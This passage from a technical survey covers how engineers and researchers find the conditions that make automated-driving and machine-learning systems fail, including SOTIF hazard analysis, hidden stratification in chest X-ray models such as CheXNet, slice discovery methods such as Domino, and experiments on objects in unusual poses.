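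Next they asked which conditions would exceed each part's limits. The camera, for example, may miss lane lines that contrast poorly with the pavement. If it misses the left line, the lane model may misplace the edge of the lane. The path-planning algorithm then steers by that edge, and the car drifts out of its lane. Drifting out of the lane is one of the study's four hazards. The others are moving into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system such as emergency braking.

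The last step was to judge the risk. Under the 2019 edition of ISO 21448, a hazardous event needs further work if it could hurt someone and the people involved could not easily prevent the harm. Becker and colleagues used crash records, where they could, to judge whether an event could hurt someone. To judge whether people could prevent the harm, they assumed the worst case, a driver who is not paying attention and does not step in. Every event they assessed met both conditions, so this step did not shorten or rank the list.

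The study produced 81 triggering events and 126 possible countermeasures. Fifty-nine of the events concern limits of the system. For example, a radar may miss a motorcycle because of its thin profile, and the tracking algorithm may follow a truck's cab but not the flatbed trailer behind it. The other 22 concern the driver's interaction with the car, such as a driver mistaking another system's warning for one from the highway chauffeur.

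Many of these entries are not strictly triggers. Of the seven entries for the lane model, only two name something on the road: an off-ramp or branching lane that resembles a continuation of the lane, and skid marks or old markings that resemble lane lines. The other five describe an error or a delay without naming a cause, for instance that the algorithm may misjudge how straight the lines are. A tester cannot stage a misjudgement the way they can stage skid marks. Long handmade lists are also hard to keep consistent. Four entries refer to a hazard "H6", which does not exist in the study, and none refers to the fourth hazard, interference with another safety system.

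The right level of detail is unclear too. The 2019 edition includes both general examples, such as road conditions that return misleading radar echoes, and specific ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Becker and colleagues kept their entries general but showed how to refine one, dividing lane lines with poor contrast into raised markers such as cat's eyes, a change of surface from asphalt to concrete, and short markings in a construction zone. Specific entries are easier to test, but the number of possible entries is almost unlimited.

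### Guide words

Safety engineers use guide words to make the questioning more systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique the chemical industry developed in the 1970s, analysts pair each property of a part with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" and ask what each pair could mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of pairing a valve's flow with "too much", which suggests a valve that lets too much through. The same paper warns that the standard method has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) is one attempt to adapt the technique, with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

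An earlier adaptation, *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015), covers computer vision in general. It models vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm interprets the camera's data. Anything that causes information to be lost along the way is a hazard. The model has seven locations with 52 properties in total, and pairing each property with each of the 17 guide words gave 884 pairs to consider. Some pairs made no sense, while others suggested several hazards.

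The result was a public checklist of 947 entries, which according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger took nine experts a year. By 2022 the checklist had grown to 1,470 entries. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) selected 954 of these as relevant to changes in an image, but applied its method to only eight kinds of change.

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) contains a later list for lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In one row, the location is an object, the property is its reflectance, and the guide word is "no". The researchers interpret this as an object too dark to return a signal, so the lidar cannot detect it. A pair of cameras that judges distance by matching visible texture also has trouble with such an object. All 136 lidar entries link to a camera entry in this way, so engineers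 can see where a backup sensor might fail together with the first.

Some evidence suggests that these lists identify real difficulties. The 2015 study compared six algorithms for stereo vision and found that they did clearly worse than their own average where the listed hazards were present. For the lidar list, Zendel and colleagues ran image classifiers on about 41,000 frames of recorded driving. The classifiers picked out 3,455 cases in which the camera image was too bright, too dark or obscured by particles such as spray, and people then inspected the lidar data for each. The lidar data had gaps or false points in two thirds of the cases with particles, but in only about 8% of the overexposed ones. The 8% figure makes lidar look more reliable than it is, because many overexposed frames merely contained bright sky, where a laser has nothing to hit. The result for particles suggests that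 lidar can't be counted on to make up for a camera obscured by spray, such as one behind a truck on a wet road.

Guide words can only prompt questions about properties that the analysts have listed. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) concludes that success depends heavily on the analysts' ability, and that the choice of properties is especially important. If nobody lists an object's reflectance, for example, the guide words will not prompt the team to consider the invisible black car.

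### Systems-theoretic analysis

Guide-word analysis works from a part towards the harm, while systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and works back. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, in this case crashes, and list the controller commands that could lead to them. They ask when giving each command, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous, and then look for circumstances that could lead the controller to do any of these.

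A lane-centring system can command the car to shift left or right, which is dangerous if the car leaves its lane. To find out how this might happen, Becker and colleagues went through the variables in a US database of fatal crashes, which include erratic driving by others. When lane lines are missing, the highway chauffeur can follow the vehicle ahead instead, so if that vehicle swerves, the car will too. As a countermeasure, Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the lead vehicle's path with landmarks along the road.

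An analysis of each part separately could easily miss this trigger, because the tracker follows the right vehicle and the steering responds correctly to the tracker. The danger comes from the rule that connects them. STPA can also treat the driver as a second controller, who can steer, brake or switch the system off. One resulting entry describes a driver who accidentally deactivates the system by the way they rest their hands on the steering wheel.

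### How scene factors multiply

Both techniques need a set of conditions. A taxonomy sorts the conditions into categories, while an ontology also records relations between them, such as snow reducing visibility and grip. Software can use these relations to assemble scenes and leave out impossible ones.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, built a layered taxonomy for a robot vehicle that brakes when its lidars detect an obstacle. In the taxonomy, environmental conditions include weather, which includes rain, snow and fog, each with degrees such as light, medium and heavy. They added one condition at a time to a simple scene of a dry one-way road with a fixed object at the end.

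Their row for heavy rain, meaning more than 7.6 millimetres an hour, runs from wet asphalt to a longer braking distance to a collision. The robot brakes when the object is closer than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this distance is about 40 metres. The formula allows for the robot speeding up before it reacts. At constant speed it needs only 33 metres to stop on a dry road. If rain reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s², it would need 46 metres and hit the object. The limit is about 3.7 m/s², so heavy rain is a trigger only if it makes the road slippery enough to push the deceleration below that value, and someone has to measure whether it does.

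Adding one condition at a time keeps the analysis manageable, but many triggers are combinations. Becker and colleagues listed 210 scene variables. Of these, 31 describe the general type of road, 45 local features such as curves and bridges, 84 changing conditions of normal driving such as rain, and 50 unusual events such as a pedestrian darting into the road. Choosing one variable from each group gives

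31 × 45 × 84 × 50 = 5,859,000 scenes.

A simulator that spent one minute on each scene would need 11 years to cover them all. Some of these scenes are impossible, but the count also leaves out different intensities of rain and scenes with two unusual events. Each scene can produce a vast number of images. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels has about 10^739,811 possible versions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes the same combinatorial explosion when developers try to collect test data for every condition on a checklist.

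Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every scene. The 210 variables form 21,945 pairs, but a single scene that sets one variable in each of the study's 41 subcategories contains 820 of them. A fairly small set of scenes can therefore include every pair that could occur together, but it may miss a trigger that needs three conditions, such as a half-hidden pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk.

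### Finding triggers that the experts left out

An expert's list of triggering conditions does not show which ones are missing. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) looked for omissions in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* by comparing experts' expectations with recorded data. They studied a neural network that detects vehicles using four lidars on a car's roof. Most of the recordings came from European highways. They counted a labelled vehicle without a matching detection as a miss.

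Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others, with a probability for each influence. In their network, the chance of a miss depended directly on occlusion (something hides the vehicle), truncation (part of it is outside the field of view) and reflection. Weather acted indirectly, through the state of the road and the light. A Bayesian network gives the probability of a complete description as a product,

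P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where the parents of a condition are those that influence it directly. Adee and colleagues obtained the individual probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data. If 1,000 vehicles shared one combination of occlusion, truncation and reflection, and the detector missed 300 of them, the network would put the chance of a miss in those circumstances at 30%.

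They then searched the remaining 20% for surprises. For each vehicle, they looked up the probability the network had assigned to the actual outcome. An outcome was surprising if its probability was among the lowest 5% in the training data. About 5% of outcomes should be surprising by chance, so the method flagged any scene with a larger share. For example, if the detector misses four vehicles in plain view in a scene with 40, those misses are 10% of the outcomes, and the method flags the scene. In a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles, one surprise is enough. An unexpected success also counts as a surprise, so a flag means that the network predicted the detector's results poorly, not necessarily that the detector made many errors.

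On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for their pattern of misses. They found no explanation for the misses in 29 scenes and accepted them as random. In the other 33, they identified possible triggers, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions, but also cars loaded on a trailer. They also found labelling errors in the data.

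The data had no labels for cars on trailers, so Adee and colleagues could not test that idea. For the candidates they could test, they revised the network, relearned its probabilities and counted the flagged scenes. They also tried removing truncation, which the experts had included.

| What the network predicts | Revision | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Add traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
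| Misses | Add highway or urban setting | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Misses | Add vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Misses | Remove truncation | +0.5% | Inconclusive |
| Occlusion | Add traffic density | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Reflection | Add traffic density | +7.8% | Rejected |

Traffic density was the only new trigger the experts accepted. Vehicles in dense traffic hide one another, so density makes occlusion, a known trigger, more common. But density also improved the prediction of misses in a network that already included occlusion, which suggests that dense traffic causes misses in some other way as well.

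The percentages describe how well the network fits the data. The detector itself did not change, and it missed the same vehicles as before. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that density could be standing in for a third condition that nobody has modelled. They also tested the idea on random splits of the recordings that had suggested it, and new drives would provide stronger evidence. The result for urban settings was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from towns. (Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the whole dataset as about 20,000.)

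The method works best when the training data contain no examples of the missing trigger. If examples are common, the network learns a higher miss rate without identifying the cause, and later misses are less surprising. A random split of the data makes this likely. The search also still depends on experts to interpret the strange scenes it finds, and in almost half of the scenes flagged for misses they could not say what was strange.

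### Imagination and probability

Experts can identify triggering conditions without waiting for failures, which is a great advantage when triggers are rare. They can write down a condition that occurs once in ten million kilometres as quickly as one that occurs every day. When an entry names a cause, designers can also see what to change. For instance, they might add a radar where fog blocks a camera's view.

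But the list can include only the triggers that its authors think of. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that any analysis would capture every trigger, and the experts they interviewed doubted that anyone could fully eliminate the unknown dangerous scenarios of Area 3. The problem is worse for learned models, because engineers can work out from physics what will blind a camera but have no comparable theory of what will make a neural network fail. The highway study has a similar imbalance even for generic algorithms, since nearly all its camera entries give a circumstance while many of its algorithm entries give only an error.

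Lists also seldom say how often a trigger occurs. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues put heavy rain in the lowest of four exposure classes, which is a judgement and not a measured frequency. Becker and colleagues show what a numerical estimate would require. Let P₁ be the probability of meeting a trigger that requires the driver to take over, P₂ the probability that the system does not notice the problem and so gives no alert, and P₃ and P₄ the probabilities that the driver fails to prevent harm without and with an alert. If these are independent, the overall risk is

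P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄].

Suppose such a trigger occurs once in 10,000 miles, the system misses one in ten, and drivers fail half the time without an alert and 2% of the time with one. There would then be 6.8 uncontrolled events per million miles. Ordinary light vehicles on US highways have 43 lane-changing crashes per billion miles. The system would match that rate only if no more than about one in 160 uncontrolled events ended in a crash. Becker and colleagues note that data for the four probabilities are not readily available, and that some of the probabilities will differ between systems.

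No mature procedure for this analysis had emerged by 2025. ISO 21448 recommends several kinds of analysis, but Adee and colleagues found no concrete method in it for discovering new triggers. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues presented their own procedure as a basis for a more mature one. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covered 51 papers published up to 2023, along with some from 2024. It found no unified criteria for evaluating safety measures and noted that results vary because they rely on expert knowledge. Two teams could therefore produce different lists of triggers for the same car, with no agreed way to decide which was better.

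One 2024 study in the review used large language models to help with hazard analysis. The models produced relevant safety goals when given structured prompts, but people had to check for mistakes. Current models are much more capable and might suggest triggers that a small team would overlook. Engineers would still need data from actual driving to learn how often each trigger occurs.

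## Weak subgroups found in recorded data

Recorded data can reveal triggers that no expert thought of and show how often they occur. A slice is a subgroup of inputs that share a describable feature. Developers can compare a model's outputs with the labels on a set of inputs and look for slices where errors are unusually common. An average score can hide such a slice if most inputs lie outside it.

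Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Most of these patients already have a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | X-rays | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

The model detects 88% of patients with a collapsed lung on average, but it misses two in five of those without a drain. The average depends on what share of these patients have a drain. In an emergency department where only one in ten patients with a collapsed lung has a drain, the same model would detect 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63.5%, of cases.

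### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) describe a real case of this kind in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class such as "collapsed lung" contains distinct subgroups that nobody has labelled, so no test measures performance on them separately.

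They examined a public copy of CheXNet, a neural network for reading chest X-rays. Its data came from CXR14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The X-rays are labelled for 14 conditions but not for drains. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for drains so the team could score the two subgroups separately.

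The measure was the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. When the network predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not.

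The drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed and is at almost no risk from the collapse, while an untreated collapse can be fatal. The network did best on patients with drains, who needed it least. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected the network's performance on those patients.

A second experiment, on everyday photographs, showed that average accuracy can change little when a model gets worse on one subgroup. When the team removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training images, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

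The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network relied on drains, because the images without drains may have been harder to classify. Untreated collapses are often small, and radiologists miss them too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could have widened the gap.

### Later clinical studies

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations by running CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, labelled for drains and for the size of the collapse. In one comparison, the patients with a collapsed lung had no drain and the patients without a collapse had one. The AUC was 0.59 for the smallest collapses, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.55 for the largest. When the patients with a collapse had a drain and those without a collapse had none, the AUC was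 between 0.80 and 0.88. If difficulty were the main problem, the network should have performed well on large collapses in both comparisons.

The first comparison was deliberately unfavourable, because few patients without a collapsed lung have a drain. The team's set of 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit, none of which showed drains, is a better guide to ordinary use. On these X-rays, the model's AUC was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.79). Trainee radiologists reached 0.96 as a group, and trainee doctors from other specialties reached 0.84.

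Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues saw it in both CXR14 and a second large collection, CheXpert. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), researchers trained a separate network to detect drains, used it to label CXR14, and closely reproduced the original result.

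But some models lack this weakness, so it is not inherent in the task. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), writing in *BMJ Open*, tested a network trained to recognise up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and no subgroup, including those defined by drains, fell below the overall result by the 0.05 they had set as a clinically important margin. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains and reports AUCs above 0.94 for both of its systems.

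Labelling a known subgroup has also become easy. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. But someone first has to suspect that drains matter, and hospital records seldom help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the ways medical models fail do not always match the attributes developers have on file.

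### How automatic slice discovery works

Slice discovery means searching for weak subgroups without knowing in advance what defines them. In a simple version, the researchers in the 2020 study grouped X-rays of collapsed lungs by how similarly the network represented them, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first group and 84% of the second. However, the same method failed to separate the known subgroups in X-rays of bones and joints.

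*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fuller method that later work still uses as a benchmark. It first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that places images and phrases in the same embedding space.

The next step is to cluster the inputs by both content and error. *AIA²* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, gives the reason. Clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by the model's outputs alone lumps unrelated inputs together. Domino assumes that each slice has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical true label and a typical prediction. How well an input fits slice j is

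P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ,

where P(j) is the slice's share of the data, z the input's embedding, y its true label and ŷ the model's prediction. Domino adds this up over all slices and adjusts the slices until the whole dataset fits as well as possible. A larger γ makes each slice more uniform in its kind of error, and a smaller one makes its members more alike in content.

Domino then describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a slice of missed pedestrians, the subtraction would remove what pedestrians have in common, and the remainder might match "parked van".

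Finally, developers should check the description on new data. They gather fresh images of pedestrians near parked vans, including those the detector handles correctly, and measure the error rate. They need the correct cases to tell whether a condition makes errors more likely or is just common in the data. If 90% of a detector's misses occur in daylight, but 90% of all its images do too, then its error rate is no higher in daylight than at other times.

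### Scores on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the weak slices in a real model, so researchers plant some and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice. A rare slice made up 1% to 10% of its class. A noisy-label slice had unusually many wrong labels. A correlation slice contained the exceptions to a usual link between the correct answer and another feature, such as collapsed lungs without the drains that usually accompany them.

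Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods recovered at most 23%. The researchers had built the slices from existing labels, so these weaknesses were known to exist and had convenient names, but Domino still missed almost two thirds of them. In photographs, its first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) improved on this in tests on 886 settings from the same benchmark. Its method links each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then searches for a set of limited size with high losses (a measure of how wrong the model is) and many links between its members. The scores below are the average share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice.

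| Kind of planted slice | Domino | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Noisy label | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| Correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Both methods did worst on correlation slices, which is worrying because the chest drain problem is of this kind. In Domino's own tests on photographs, it even did worse than a crude method that only grouped inputs by their true label and the model's prediction.

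Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the tested model's own embeddings did badly on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, whereas a general-purpose embedding may not. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clustering a model's own embeddings can miss errors that come from how a machine took the image.

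### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Clustering often produces groups with no recognisable theme, so several newer methods describe the inputs before looking for errors. *HiBug2* (2025) uses AI models to tag images with attributes and then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, starts from hypotheses instead. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the data. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

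For a test, three experts defined 42 weak slices from the real mistakes of four object detectors and a model that outlines objects. Human annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to the slices. On the detection slices, the method proposed 102 hypotheses. Of these, 74% were relevant to a known slice, and together the hypotheses covered 90% of the known slices. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the known slices. A developer using it would have had to discard more than 2,300 irrelevant candidates. However, a language model judged relevance. The researchers had also erased every model error outside the defined slices, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

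*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as a bird's size, and then bases its answer on them. The researchers can change one predicted concept and see whether the answer changes, which ties the explanation to the model's own calculation. On four datasets with two known slices each, between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical members belonged to the right slice, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same networks. However, developers need concept labels and a network of this type.

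These scores depend heavily on the test. Waterbirds, one of the four datasets, contains land birds and water birds, and its known slices are the birds on the wrong background. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect score for Domino on it, but Konforti and colleagues report 53% for an ordinary network. A likely reason is that the standard validation images include many birds on the wrong background, while Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where such birds are scarce. If so, the high score mainly shows that Domino can find a weakness when examples of it are common.

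Judging a slice by its ten most typical members can also overstate how well it matches a known slice. In the same test, only 5% of all the inputs in Domino's matched slices belonged to the known slices. Estimates of how often a trigger occurs, or how often the model fails on it, would be badly wrong if they were based on such a slice.

### Small slices and many comparisons

A subgroup with few examples gives an imprecise error rate. In the 2020 study, a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of 38 subtle ones. If that 90% means 34 out of 38, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 96%. The network is probably worse on subtle fractures, but it could be missing anywhere from one in 25 to nearly one in four of them.

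Searching many small slices increases the risk of finding one that looks weak only by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of inputs wrong and has no weak slice. A random group of ten inputs has a 7% chance of containing three or more errors. If a program examines 1,000 such groups, about 70 will have an observed error rate at least three times the average.

Statistical corrections can remove these false alarms, but they can also hide real weaknesses in small slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 3,666 slices, a slice should be flagged only if chance alone would produce a result that extreme about once in 73,000 tries. A slice of ten inputs would need at least seven errors. A slice with a true error rate of 30% would have that many only about 1% of the time.

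A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that pass. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of their check gives stable results under this correction. Their default version is more doubtful because it searches many small windows of data, some with as few as five objects, for the steepest rise in errors, and the steepest of many noisy slopes can easily be steep by chance.

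Another safeguard is to compare the real subgroups with random ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subgroup labels in their set of photographs and found that the variance in accuracy between subgroups fell by 66% on average. The real subgroups therefore differed by more than chance, but the random ones still showed about a third as much variance. *FailureScope* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It groups 1,253 difficult tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them. None of 1,000 random shuffles gave clusters as distinct as the real ones, which scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The real clusters are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the low score means they overlap a great deal.

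The best protection against chance findings is to choose a suspicious slice in one set of data and measure it in another, because the second test then involves only one comparison. With 100 new examples, an error rate of 30% would stand out clearly from an average of 10%. But if the slice makes up one input in 10,000, finding 100 examples requires collecting about a million inputs.

### Missing triggers and misleading causes

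Recorded data is valuable because its inputs are real. Developers can estimate the harm from a slice by multiplying how often it occurs by its error rate, provided that the recordings resemble actual use and the labels are right. Neither condition is certain, even in the chest drain example. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of collapsed-lung cases from CXR14 in which 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had drains, far below the 80% in the earlier test set.

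A search cannot find a trigger that is absent from the data. An estimate of the unseen mass can indicate how much is missing, but not which inputs are missing. Even a large archive may hold too few examples of a trigger. With the earlier figures of one input in 10,000 and a 20% failure rate, a collection the size of CXR14 would contain about 11 examples of the trigger and two errors, too few to detect with any of these methods.

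Recorded data can also lack a trigger because two features always occur together. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports that its images of diabetic eye disease were 1,024 pixels wide, while images of the other classes were 512 pixels wide. Width alone correctly identified the disease in all but two of 11,223 images. A model that relied on image resolution would make almost no errors on such data, so no slice would look weak until a clinic used a different camera. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security for this reason.

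When a search finds a weak slice, the feature its members share may not be the cause, and a fix aimed at that feature may miss the problem. Earlier studies had found that networks detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to look for an explanation and suspected chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. In CheXpert, for instance, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers balanced the test set for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant.

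The method also identified heart-monitor cables as a new possible source of error in detecting atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays checked from the slice where the network performed worst and 10% of those from the slice where it performed best. Among patients with the condition, the figures were 50% and 99%. A network that treats cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. But sicker patients are more likely to be on a monitor, and they differ in many other ways, so the cables may not be the cause.

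Statistical adjustment can rule out some of these alternatives. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, found that distortion of the breast tissue still predicted missed abnormalities after adjustment for breast density, race and age, whereas density and race did not. But researchers can adjust only for features that have been recorded.

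Automatic descriptions can mislead as well. For one group of women whom a network had misclassified as men, Domino gave the description "man", which repeats the error. Even a correct description may be incomplete. Konforti and colleagues found that their network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not cause the errors. In one slice, an error also required the network to misjudge the bird's size. To establish what the background contributes, researchers would have to change it while leaving the bird unchanged.

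## Experiments that vary how unusual an input is

In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the task the same, vary how common the input or its answer is, and measure accuracy. If accuracy falls for the rarer cases and nothing else differs, then rarity in the training distribution made the input a trigger. Unusual inputs tend to be harder in other ways too, so the results depend on how well the researchers control for those differences.

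### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested image classifiers on 3D computer models of 30 objects (20 vehicles and ten street items such as traffic lights). A graphics program drew each object against a plain background, so its pose could change while everything else stayed the same. The main network, Google's Inception-v3, picks one of 1,000 labels for each image. It was right 83% of the time on views that are common in photographs, such as a school bus standing on its wheels, and 77% of the time on real photographs, so the artificial images did not themselves lower its accuracy. When the researchers placed the objects at random positions and angles, its accuracy for the median object was 3.09%.

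Part of the drop came from distance rather than strange angles. Many random positions put the object much farther from the camera than common views do, and the network's correct answers came mostly from objects close to it. A second test separated the effects of angle and distance by starting from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changing one property at a time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards by a random angle caused errors in 83% of cases, and a tilt of about eight degrees was typically enough to cause one. The network also did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

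The best evidence that rarity in training was responsible comes from retraining. Alcorn and colleagues added images of the 30 objects in difficult poses to the training data of AlexNet, an older network. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. The test was the same as before, and only the training distribution had changed. (The dolphin experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worked the other way round, by making a familiar animal rare.)

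But on seven objects left out of the retraining, the error rate was still 89.2%. Training on one overturned bus barely helped the network recognise a different one. This is evidence against the idea that one repair will remove many related triggers, although 30 objects is a small collection and a larger one might have worked better.

The study also showed that the errors carry over to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled, the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 got 99.9% and 99.4% wrong, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, got 75.5% wrong. AlexNet's figure is weak evidence of a shared weakness, since it also failed on 99.7% of random poses. Stronger evidence is that ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, even though there were 999 possible wrong labels, which suggests that a second network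 trained on the same photographs would be a poor backup.

The experiment made an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, so none of these percentages is an error rate in use. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows an object in a strange pose, and the network fails on 97% of those images and 17% of the rest. Strange poses would then cause less than 1% of its errors. They could still cause a larger share of the harm, because missing an overturned lorry is dangerous.

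### How far vision models have improved

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 newer networks on rotated objects. One of the best, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses, compared with 97% in the earlier study. The two studies used different objects and poses, but the improvement is too large for that to be the only reason.

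In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people. Each person or network saw an object and chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9% and the best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong, which made the test harder for networks, but the best network still reached only 82% on the rest. Models that handle both text and images showed the same weakness, except for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 97.7%.

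People also got worse at recognising rotated objects when they saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. Their performance on upright objects dropped much less. Objects in unusual poses apparently take more work to recognise, even for viewers with a lifetime of experience. Some of the networks' difficulty may therefore come from the images themselves rather than from their rarity in training.

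Solving the pose problem did not make models reliable on other unusual images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers added an extra leg to animals in pictures and asked five models to count the legs. Average accuracy was 2.12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the model that did well on rotated objects, got none right. Accuracy was slightly lower for birds than for mammals, which may be because thin legs are hard to see, but it was very low for both. The researchers conclude that the models mostly answered from memory. A model that does this would seem able to count when shown ordinary animals. *CounterCount* (2026) is a later attempt to diagnose the same bias.

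### Probable and improbable answers

Language models allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can estimate how common a piece of text is. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training would affect accuracy even on tasks where the probability of the text should not matter.

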